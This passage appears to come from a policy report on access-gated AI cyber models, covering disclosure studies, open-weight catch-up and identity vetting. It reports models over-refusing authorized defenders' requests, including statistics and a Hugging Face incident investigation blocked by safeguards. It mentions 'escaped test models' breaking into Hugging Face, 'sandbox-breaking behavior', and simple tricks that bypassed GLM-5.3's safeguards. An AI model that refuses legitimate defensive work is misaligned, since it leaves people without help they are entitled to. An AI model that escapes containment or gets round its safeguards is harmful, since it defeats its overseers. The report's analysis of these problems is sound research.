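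The comparison depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed similar trends if the Glasswing firms had not been given access. Mosk tested this by pretending the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect. The two groups also showed no clear difference in trend in the months before the Glasswing firms got access.

### Disclosures and repairs

The table gives the estimated effect of access on the Glasswing firms. The main comparison covers the six months before April 2026 and the six months starting that month. For the shares of flaws that attackers exploited, the periods depend on how long Mosk had to wait to see whether an attack followed.

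| Outcome | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large firms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40%, weak evidence |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Up about 150% | Not reported |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, not significant |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, not significant | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
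| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

An increase of 120 per cent is about 36 extra flaws disclosed per firm each month, on top of the usual 29. The gains varied widely between firms. Google went from about 70 disclosures a month before the launch to 671 over the summer, while the Linux Foundation barely changed and JPMorganChase published none at any time.

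The model found serious flaws as well as trivial ones. High-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw in the catalogue, increased the most. The number of flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login roughly doubled. Memory errors also roughly doubled. AI finds these easily because they make a program crash, but flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose just as much.

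The firms also seem to have found new flaws rather than published a backlog. The median time between reserving a catalogue number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22. The number of flaws that the firms' own teams had found rose from about four per firm each month to 32.

Mosk found no sign, among flaws that became public, that finding more of them had overwhelmed the people who fix them. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports outsiders' findings to software makers and records when it did so. The Glasswing firms fixed the flaws in these records as quickly as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users.

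### Attacks on the disclosed flaws

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so extra disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk looked for such an increase in two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency and one from the security company VulnCheck.

After the launch, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to the share for Chinese firms. Most of the fall came from zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them. But the Glasswing firms together still disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, the same number as before the launch.

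The share of disclosed flaws that attackers are using can fall while the number they are using stays the same. If a firm discloses 100 flaws and attackers are using two of them, the share is 2 per cent. If the firm then finds another 100 that no attacker knows about, the share falls to 1 per cent, although its customers face the same two attacks.

The result is still good news for disclosure, because attackers do not seem to have made much use of the additional flaws. Other people did write and publish exploit code, and the number of Glasswing flaws with such code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures.

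It is too early to say that Mythos prevented attacks. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. But the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably already prepared most of the ones they used by September when the launch happened. Mosk's estimates rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

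The comparison with Chinese firms rests on especially little data here. Attackers exploited only eight of those firms' flaws within three months, compared with 59 for the Glasswing firms. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the Glasswing firms. Mosk treats the fall in the exploited share as suggestive rather than established.

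### Outside researchers looked elsewhere

The project also affected outsiders who search for flaws to earn bug bounties. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams credited in the records with finding at least one flaw in 2024. None worked for a Glasswing firm, and they could use only publicly available models. Those who had focused on the Glasswing firms' code now had to compete with the firms' own staff, who had Mythos.

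After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it than one who had never worked on it, relative to their earlier records. Such a researcher also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other firms outside China. The chance of reporting anything in a given month did not change, so researchers had moved to other code rather than left the market.

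The effect is small for most individuals. Among the 981 researchers who had done more than half their work on Glasswing code, it amounts to about one fewer reported flaw per researcher in that code every two years. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch, because these researchers' reports on Glasswing code were already falling slowly during 2025.

Outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled. Most of the increase came from people with no credits in 2024, some of whom may have been using public AI models. The established specialists' share of reports fell.

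Mosk counts credited flaws, not hours or income, so a researcher who finds as many bugs as before, but in less familiar code and for firms that pay smaller bounties, could be working harder for less money. The move benefited everyone else by bringing more scrutiny to software whose makers did not have the model.

### How much of the rise came from Mythos

Anthropic did not pick its partners at random. They have some of the best security teams in the world and might have pulled ahead in 2026 without Mythos. Mosk's checks make this less likely to be the full explanation. When Mosk allows the Glasswing firms their own upward trend from January 2024, their disclosures are still about twice as high, and no single firm accounts for the result.

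Other American models complicate the estimate more seriously. Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, and both companies released strong ones that spring. Mosk allowed for a separate change from February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and the estimated effect of Mythos fell from about 120 to about 63 per cent. The second figure may be too low, because the February change also absorbs some of the effect of early Mythos use in March. But the check does not account for OpenAI's models, which at least one Glasswing firm, Palo Alto Networks, was also using.

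The 26 large firms outside China are a better comparison in this respect, because they could use the same public models. Compared with them, the estimated increase is only about 40 per cent, and it is less certain. Part of the difference is timing, because this comparison includes only April and May, when the gap with the Chinese firms was also still modest. The largest gains came from June onwards, when firms outside the original group were improving too. Oracle went from 28 disclosures a month before the launch to more than 700 over the summer, more than Google or Microsoft. It is not public whether Oracle had Mythos by then.

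Disclosure rules also differ. Since 2021, Chinese law has required firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has restricted what researchers may publish. There is no sign in the figures that the authorities tightened these rules in April 2026, which would have reduced Chinese disclosures and made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. Chinese disclosures rose from about 157 to 193 a month, and the share that went through independent organisations outside the firms' control hardly changed. Flaws that never reached a public database are not counted.

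Project Glasswing also brought attention and money, including up to $100 million in credits for using the model. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if firms had spent as much on looking. It points to curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. In other software, the model's main advantage may have been that it raised fewer false alarms and could prove a flaw was real by exploiting it, which saves staff time.

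Mosk's study therefore measures the effect of the whole package, including the model, the credits and the publicity. An access programme that only makes a model refuse less often, and leaves small firms to pay for their own use, might have less effect.

### Other counts of the same flaws

Epoch AI also counted serious flaws disclosed by 21 large software organisations, some of which were not in Glasswing at the launch. Before the announcement, the most they had disclosed in a month was about 490. They disclosed about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI attributes some of the rise to greater interest in looking for bugs.

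According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), organisations of all kinds published 5,923 flaws in March and 17,223 in November. From June to September, they published an average of about 11,200 a month, compared with about 1,900 a month from the Glasswing firms in Mosk's data. Most of the new disclosures therefore concerned other software, and early access to one model cannot directly explain them.

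Anthropic's own figure is larger, but it counts flaws found rather than flaws disclosed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Partners had reached that number within about a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, a rate at which 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months to disclose. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure covers more organisations, but it suggests that many known flaws were still waiting to be repaired. Mosk's data on repair times exclude those flaws because he measured only flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed.

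### From a published repair to a safe computer

A patch protects only the people who install it, and Mosk has no data on installation. If a hospital waits two months to install a patch for its patient portal, it stays exposed until then, even though the software maker's record looks excellent.

Publishing a fix can even make things worse for a while. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. With $1,000 of computing power, the model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent releases. The attacks required a victim only to load a web page. This was an experiment, but an attacker could have done the same without passing anyone's check.

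Mosk's data also stop before much of the autumn's trouble. His main comparison ends in September, and his one-month measure of attacks covers flaws published up to August. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in October, including one in the software platform GitLab, that led people to call the month "Black October".

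### How long the lead lasted

When Glasswing began, its members had a clear advantage. Mosk cites scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's strongest public model, GPT-5.5, scored 40.7, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. Attackers outside Glasswing could get even less help than these scores suggest, because the public versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 block much of this work. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, scored 21.4.

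In July, two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, then about to become the strongest open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports ExploitBench scores of 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3 and 76.2 per cent for the leading US models. The US models reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code they like, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

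Researchers also express the gap as a delay, by finding the earlier closed model that a new open-weight model matches.

| Test | Open-weight model | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
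| AISI, December 2026, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months to release, 5 to download |

The first three rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare. The fourth comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The delay has shortened since 2025, but not steadily during 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the delay has broadly held, while the models anyone can download have become much more skilled.

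The first Glasswing partners' head start over open-weight models probably lasted between four and seven months. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that it ended in August with the release of GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits on its own. Simple tricks got past that model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. Barry's estimate of six or seven months suggests a slightly longer lead, because counting back that far from August gives a date before Mythos Preview's release. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5, the somewhat stronger successor to Mythos Preview, on three of AISI's new simulated networks. The 24-week head start that worked best in the game model of early access falls within the four-to-seven-month range.

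Gating may have slowed the followers a little. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because its developer had trained it on Claude's answers, and Claude's safeguards block the most advanced offensive requests. If so, restrictions that keep attackers from using a model's most dangerous skills also keep rivals from copying them. The effect did not last long, given how well Kimi K3.1 Pro did a few months later.

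The closed models have since moved ahead again. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built a better-defended network with no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake made the start easier than intended. Even so, restricting access to the newest models still withholds abilities that attackers would want, though restricting a model only as capable as Mythos Preview now withholds much less.

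### Helping defenders and keeping attackers out

There is fairly strong evidence that early access helped the firms that had it, although the size of the benefit depends on the comparison. The steady number of exploited flaws in Mosk's study does not prove that Anthropic's restrictions kept attackers out, because Mosk assumes, without testing it, that attackers did not have the model.

The Discord group, at least, had Mythos Preview, but Mosk's data would not show this because the catalogues record that someone exploited a flaw, not which model they used. An attacker who used Mythos to find a flaw and kept the flaw secret would not appear in them. Attackers may also have stayed away from the model because older tools were good enough, in which case the number of attacks would have been just as steady without restrictions.

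The project also involved very little of the vetting that the later programmes carry out, because Anthropic picked famous companies whose identity was never in doubt. Their success is no evidence of how well a reviewer can tell a real testing firm from a front company, and only weak evidence of what a small firm would gain from the same model.

A better test would compare attacks before and after a model of similar strength became available without access checks. The open-weight releases of August and November come close to this. If lack of access was the main thing holding attackers back, the number of exploited flaws should rise in the months after those releases, and Mosk's method could detect a large increase. The NCSC reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks, but resold access and better attack software could also explain it.

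## What the checks cost independent researchers and small defenders

Project Glasswing's first partners were well-known companies that never had to prove who they were, but a freelance researcher or a small hospital has to apply for access. Until a developer approves them, they work with the general models under full safeguards. How much of a disadvantage this is depends on how much legitimate work those safeguards block.

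### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from authorized defenders, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

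The researchers measured refusals with software that searched the answers for typical phrases, such as statements of inability and warnings about misuse. They counted flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and generic answers with no usable detail. By that measure, the models refused 12.2 per cent of requests. Claude refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent. According to a summary by Scale Labs, the 12.2 per cent covers only outright refusals and would be higher if vague answers were included, so the paper's total may be too low.

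The models refused most often where the work looks most like an attack. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (closing off settings and services that an intruder could use) and 34.3 per cent of those about malware analysis. They refused 22.7 per cent of requests about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9 per cent of those about incident response, and none about reading logs.

Requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for the rest. Judging by the percentages, only about 120 requests contained such words. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but the students wrote the requests for their own purposes, so the groups may also have differed in what they asked for.

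The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, as a defender's questions about an attack naturally do. When the researchers predicted refusals from a numerical representation of each request's whole meaning, they scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using only the suspicious words and claims of permission, they scored 0.57, little better than guessing.

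Claiming permission made refusals more likely. When students mentioned that they were on the defending team or in a competition, the refusal rate was 21.8 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent when they did not. After the researchers reworded refused requests to remove these claims, the rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. Part of that fall may be chance, because retrying refused requests can only lower the rate.

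Claims of authorisation deserve some distrust, since the GTG-1002 attackers used one as their cover story. The result is therefore as much an argument for access programmes as a criticism of safeguards. If typing "I am authorised" doesn't help an honest defender, the developer needs to verify authorisation some other way.

When a model refuses a request, a person can reword it, but a software agent working alone may fail. Campbell and colleagues describe an agent that detects an intrusion, analyses the malware and then hardens the system. If refusals were independent and occurred at the rates they measured, the agent would have about a 63 per cent chance of being refused in at least one of the last two steps.

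### Blocks on newer models

No comparable public test of the late-2026 models appears to exist, but the developers have released some figures. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 made about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

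If Anthropic is right, that is an improvement for defenders, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Suppose 80 of every 100 earlier blocks hit defenders and the other 20 stopped attackers. If the new model makes 40 blocks instead of 100 and still stops all the attackers, half of its blocks are mistakes.

A block on Fable also hinders defenders less than a flat refusal would, because an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 5 also switches to a less capable model by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users can turn this off, and the conversation then pauses and they can edit the message.

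Ordinary code review has sometimes triggered the safeguards too. In a test described by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, Fable 5 initially refused outside researchers' request to review open-source code with known flaws, CyberScoop reported in June.

Even approved customers meet refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for strongly verified customers, completed only 57.3 per cent of the advanced offensive requests in the company's test. OpenAI said security researchers had complained of persistent refusals, and it trained the model's successor partly in response. Anthropic warns members of its programme that its safeguards may still block work their tier allows.

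### Five applicants

The table applies the published rules to five hypothetical applicants. "Wait" means the developer's target time for deciding on an application, which OpenAI does not state for either tier.

| Applicant | Open to them | What they must buy or prove | Wait | Still closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance bug hunter | Defense Access; Blue | Paid plans, photo ID, description of work; a hardware key for Blue | Two days at Anthropic | Red Team Access; Red |
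| Two-person testing firm, six months old | Defense Access; Blue; possibly Red | Business details and security controls; separate approval for client work | Two days, then about a week for client work at Anthropic | Red Team Access, unless the firm has an accepted credential |
| Small hospital | Defense Access; Blue | Business details, multi-factor sign-in, weekly key replacement | Two days at Anthropic | Red Team Access, without a testing team of its own |
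| Student aged 17 | Neither programme | Nothing they can supply | Until they turn 18 | All tiers |
| Researcher in an unsupported region | Neither programme where both exclude the region | Nothing they can supply | No date | All tiers |

**The freelance bug hunter** does fairly well. Anthropic counts independent bounty work as internal use, so the hunter doesn't need a second approval. Defense Access covers confirming that a flaw is real but not developing exploits. That limit is awkward for a hunter who may need a working demonstration to convince a software maker. Defense Access also requires a paid plan. On the Pro plan, Mythos models work only with extra usage credits, and on the Max and Ultra plans they share half of the weekly allowance with Fable.

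For Blue, the hunter has to buy a hardware key as well. A pair costs $68 through OpenAI's partnership with the manufacturer Yubico, less than half the retail price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key*. Only eligible users in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area see the prompt to order keys, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. Hunters elsewhere can use another make, though OpenAI currently rejects two models from the manufacturer TrustKey. With the strict login, someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good.

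A freelancer who set up a company would not automatically be eligible for Red Team Access. Anthropic's route for small firms requires at least two certified testers, so someone working alone can't use it, however experienced. A recent credit in the CVE catalogue would also be enough to apply, but it must be in the firm's name, and a freelancer's credits may all be in their own.

**The two-person firm** must wait another six months to use the small-firm route, and both founders must then hold offensive-security certifications. It could apply now if it had one recent catalogue credit in its name. This is odd, because several satisfied clients would be better evidence of a trustworthy business than a single credit.

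Meanwhile, the firm could use Claude for clients' defensive work within about nine days if Anthropic met its targets. It could not use Claude's relaxed safeguards for penetration tests, its main business. OpenAI publishes no minimum age for a company and might approve the firm for Red, but ordinary Daybreak access excludes client work, so the firm would also have to join the partner programme. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones. By the time the firm qualifies, anyone may be able to download a model as good as the one it was waiting for, though the gated models will have improved too.

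**The small hospital** can get Defense Access quickly if it already has decent account security. On Anthropic's Team plan, the relaxed safeguards apply to every user, so the hospital can't limit them to its security staff. The Enterprise plan lets an administrator assign access by role. It also includes Claude Security, which scans the customer's own code with Mythos 5.2 and which Enterprise customers can use without joining the verification programme, as Pogorelec explains. That would help if the hospital wrote its own patient portal, but not if it bought one from a supplier that doesn't share the code.

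The hospital needs an outside tester to attack the portal as an intruder would, and Anthropic tells organisations in this position that the testing firm must apply. If the hospital usually hires the two-person firm, the one-year rule also restricts the hospital.

**The student** is ineligible because of age alone. OpenAI won't approve anyone whose verification shows they are under 18, and Anthropic has long limited Claude accounts to adults. A 16-year-old could wait two years, but several generations of gated models may be released and replaced in that time. Companies have legal reasons to avoid contracts with minors, but the age limit does not measure skill or honesty. The student can still practise with an open-weight model, where no developer monitors for misuse.

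**The researcher in an unsupported region** has even less control over the outcome. OpenAI offers ordinary ChatGPT in some places where Daybreak is unavailable, but Anthropic does not sell Claude in countries such as China and Russia. Using a resold account would break the developer's rules, and Zhang and colleagues found when they tested such services that they might not run the advertised model. The practical alternative is again an open-weight model.

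### What practitioners report

The best-documented case of blocked defensive work comes from Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's escaped test models broke into in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first used leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code.

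The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. With AI, it did in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face did not say whether it had applied for vetted access. Such access might well have prevented the problem, since both companies' programmes cover incident response. The case is therefore strong evidence that the default safeguards can obstruct a real investigation, but weaker evidence that the vetting does.

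Hugging Face also had staff who could run a large model. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked what smaller organisations without the hardware to do this should do instead. Another replied that four small machines would be enough, but a hospital would still need somebody to set them up before an attack.

David Bianco, who has worked in security for more than 30 years, makes a similar complaint. In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Bianco (2026) argues that a defender needs to notice an intruder only once, and that refusals weaken this advantage by slowing or stopping automated investigations. A person can step in, but the intruder gains time. Bianco works for Talos, Cisco's research group. Cisco joined Glasswing at its launch and uses Daybreak, so he isn't simply an outsider objecting because he was denied access.

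Bianco gives no refusal rates, and Cisco sells security products. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises organisations to measure how often models refuse their work and to plan accordingly. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* describes a test of 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting for security operations. Higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses, so a defender who pays for more computation may still be refused.

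In June, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the US government's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its organiser, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories were objecting to the government's order rather than Anthropic's vetting, but their protest shows how much experienced defenders value access to these models.

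Cory Ondrejka, chief technology officer of the military software company Onebrief, wants the government to help defenders get verified access, and acknowledges that his company would benefit. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026), he writes that attackers use whatever works while defenders have to go through procurement, compliance and audits. He concedes that verified access does not remove the danger, because intruders can steal credentials.

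Customers who were granted access give more positive accounts. The technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps said in OpenAI's August announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not managed after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose the quotation, so it is weak evidence of typical results. If it is roughly right, however, a small firm without Red access is competing for the same clients with much slower tools. Bounty hunters have already responded to this kind of disadvantage by moving away from the Glasswing firms' code.

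Approval figures don't show how many honest applicants the developers turn away. Quartz (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had given verified access to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams, but neither company publishes how many applicants it refuses or why.

### Privacy, client secrets and anonymity

Even an honest applicant who gets in quickly gives up some privacy. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona collects and holds the identity document and any selfie. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, and decides how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, but it may have to disclose the data in response to a valid legal demand. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported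 that some users worried about how the companies would store and use their documents.

For security researchers, handing over an identity document matters less than letting the developer connect it to their requests to the model. Someone who analyses a government's spyware may publish under a pseudonym to avoid retaliation. Once they pass the check, the developer can link their legal name to their work, and a court may be able to demand that information. They may reasonably decide not to apply, and counts of refused applications would not include them.

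Retaining customers' requests helps protect the public from dishonest customers, but it creates some risk for honest ones because their requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A thief who broke into the data that Anthropic retains could find working attacks on many companies' software in one place.

Client confidentiality is a more immediate problem for the two-person firm. If its contract with the hospital forbids sharing test results with third parties, the firm can't send them to Claude without the hospital's consent. A freelancer on a Pro plan cannot use the retention exemptions or customer-held storage that may ease this problem for large organisations. OpenAI's Daybreak does not change a customer's existing retention terms, so it adds no new burden, but it doesn't help anyone who has not already arranged better terms.

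Hugging Face found that running its own model had an unexpected advantage, because the attack data, including stolen credentials, stayed on the company's systems. A defender who must keep such data confidential may therefore prefer a weaker open-weight model even after passing every check.

### How well the developers' replies hold up

Anthropic says that everyday secure development doesn't require its verification programme. This is largely convincing for people working on their own code, because the 2024 models answered most of the students' requests and newer ones appear to block fewer.

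A benchmark of 1,829 published vulnerabilities gives some idea of what remains out of reach. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. The difference is about 150 vulnerabilities. Ordinary users might do worse than the Opus figure suggests, because their safeguards are on. Claude Security removes much of this disadvantage for Enterprise customers.

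That reply does not cover incident response, which falls under Defense Access. In August, Anthropic encouraged all security teams doing legitimate work to apply to the programme. Investigators have to work with malware and attack commands, which the safeguards are meant to detect, and Hugging Face could not complete its analysis with the commercial models it tried.

Neither company advertises a separate fee for its lowest tier, but applicants need a paid plan, and Blue adds the price of a key. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is quick by most standards but too slow for someone who applies only after a break-in. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, and the attacker in the Argentine healthcare case needed only 90 minutes to get in. Small organisations would therefore have to apply before they know they need the access, and those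 without security staff are the least likely to do so.

Both companies also offer financial support. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for organisations that help secure open-source software. The fund provides credits for using Claude rather than cash, and began with a small number of larger grants. Anthropic had already donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations. It has also encouraged maintainers to apply for free, expedited access to an early version of its code scanner, as its *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* describes.

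The fund is about a third the size of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered for Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included some of the world's richest companies. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects may still benefit if a grant recipient finds and fixes flaws for them. That could suit them better than credits, since a volunteer who lacks time to fix known flaws gains little from a tool that finds more.

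OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. A small hospital could ask for help with the cost, though OpenAI guarantees neither funding nor access. The freelance hunter and the young testing firm fall outside those groups. Credits would not solve their main problem, because applicants can't use them to buy a tier they don't qualify for.

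The companies also expect many small defenders to benefit from the models through security products. OpenAI's partner programme puts its models into security tools and services that organisations already use, and Anthropic is doing the same with Mythos. An article in Lawfare calls for a much larger effort of this kind. It compares restricted access to a quarantine that buys time for defenders, and argues that the time is wasted unless someone decides which defenders need help most, builds tools for them and distributes those tools widely. This approach is probably the best one for a hospital with no security team, but it offers much less to a researcher who wants to investigate something no product was designed to look for.

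### Remedies for wrongful exclusion

Professional bodies could vouch for people who lack the usual paperwork. Anthropic already accepts CREST accreditation and full membership of FIRST as credentials, but only for firms. A bug bounty platform could confirm that an individual has reported valid flaws for several years and followed the rules. A university could take responsibility for a student who works under supervision.

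Vouching could also preserve some anonymity. The platform would know the researcher's legal name and tell the developer only that it had checked the person behind a particular pseudonym. The developer could still ban the pseudonym, and investigators could go to the platform with a court order. The researcher would have to trust the platform, rather than the developer, with their name, but might already do so to get paid.

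A body that vouches for applicants dishonestly or carelessly would give attackers another way to get access. A record of valid bounties is evidence of skill but not of good character. One criminal claimed to have collected bounties from companies he had extorted. The developer could limit the damage by suspending a body's right to vouch after repeated failures. The threat of suspension might make the body too cautious about newcomers, so vouching should not be the only route to access.

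For penetration tests, the owner of the target could vouch for the work. The hospital could prove to the developer that it controls the patient portal, name the testing firm and set the dates. The developer would then relax its safeguards only for that job. A six-month-old firm could qualify because the hospital's permission is better evidence than the firm's age that the test is legitimate. Anthropic already asks cloud customers to prove that they administer an account, so part of the method exists. The hard part would be making sure the model attacks only the named system.

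Bianco wants organisations to set their own safeguards and be able to lift some temporarily under authorised conditions. This would help in an emergency, when nobody can wait two days, but it would also help an intruder who had taken over the organisation's administrator account. It would be safer for the developer to approve incident responders in advance, cap the extra access they can get, and let them switch it on only when they need it. OpenAI's Daybreak switch for individual requests already works somewhat like this for approved users.

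Refused applicants also need a different reviewer who can change the decision, which OpenAI's support staff cannot do. Anthropic offers a help form after failed identity checks and an appeal form for banned accounts, but it advises applicants refused by its cyber programme to reapply. Reapplying can help someone who submitted a blurred photograph, but not someone whose only document is a temporary paper ID, which Anthropic never accepts.

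An independent panel could examine the confidential evidence and order a new decision without telling the applicant everything about the checks. It would cost money, and some impostors would appeal, but it could also measure how often developers wrongly refuse applicants, which they do not report. Suppose a developer refused 500 people, and the panel reviewed 100 of them at random and found that 20 should have been admitted. About 100 of the 500 refusals were then probably wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 65 to 140. The panel would need to choose the cases itself rather than rely on appeals, because people who appeal are likely to have stronger claims than those who give up.
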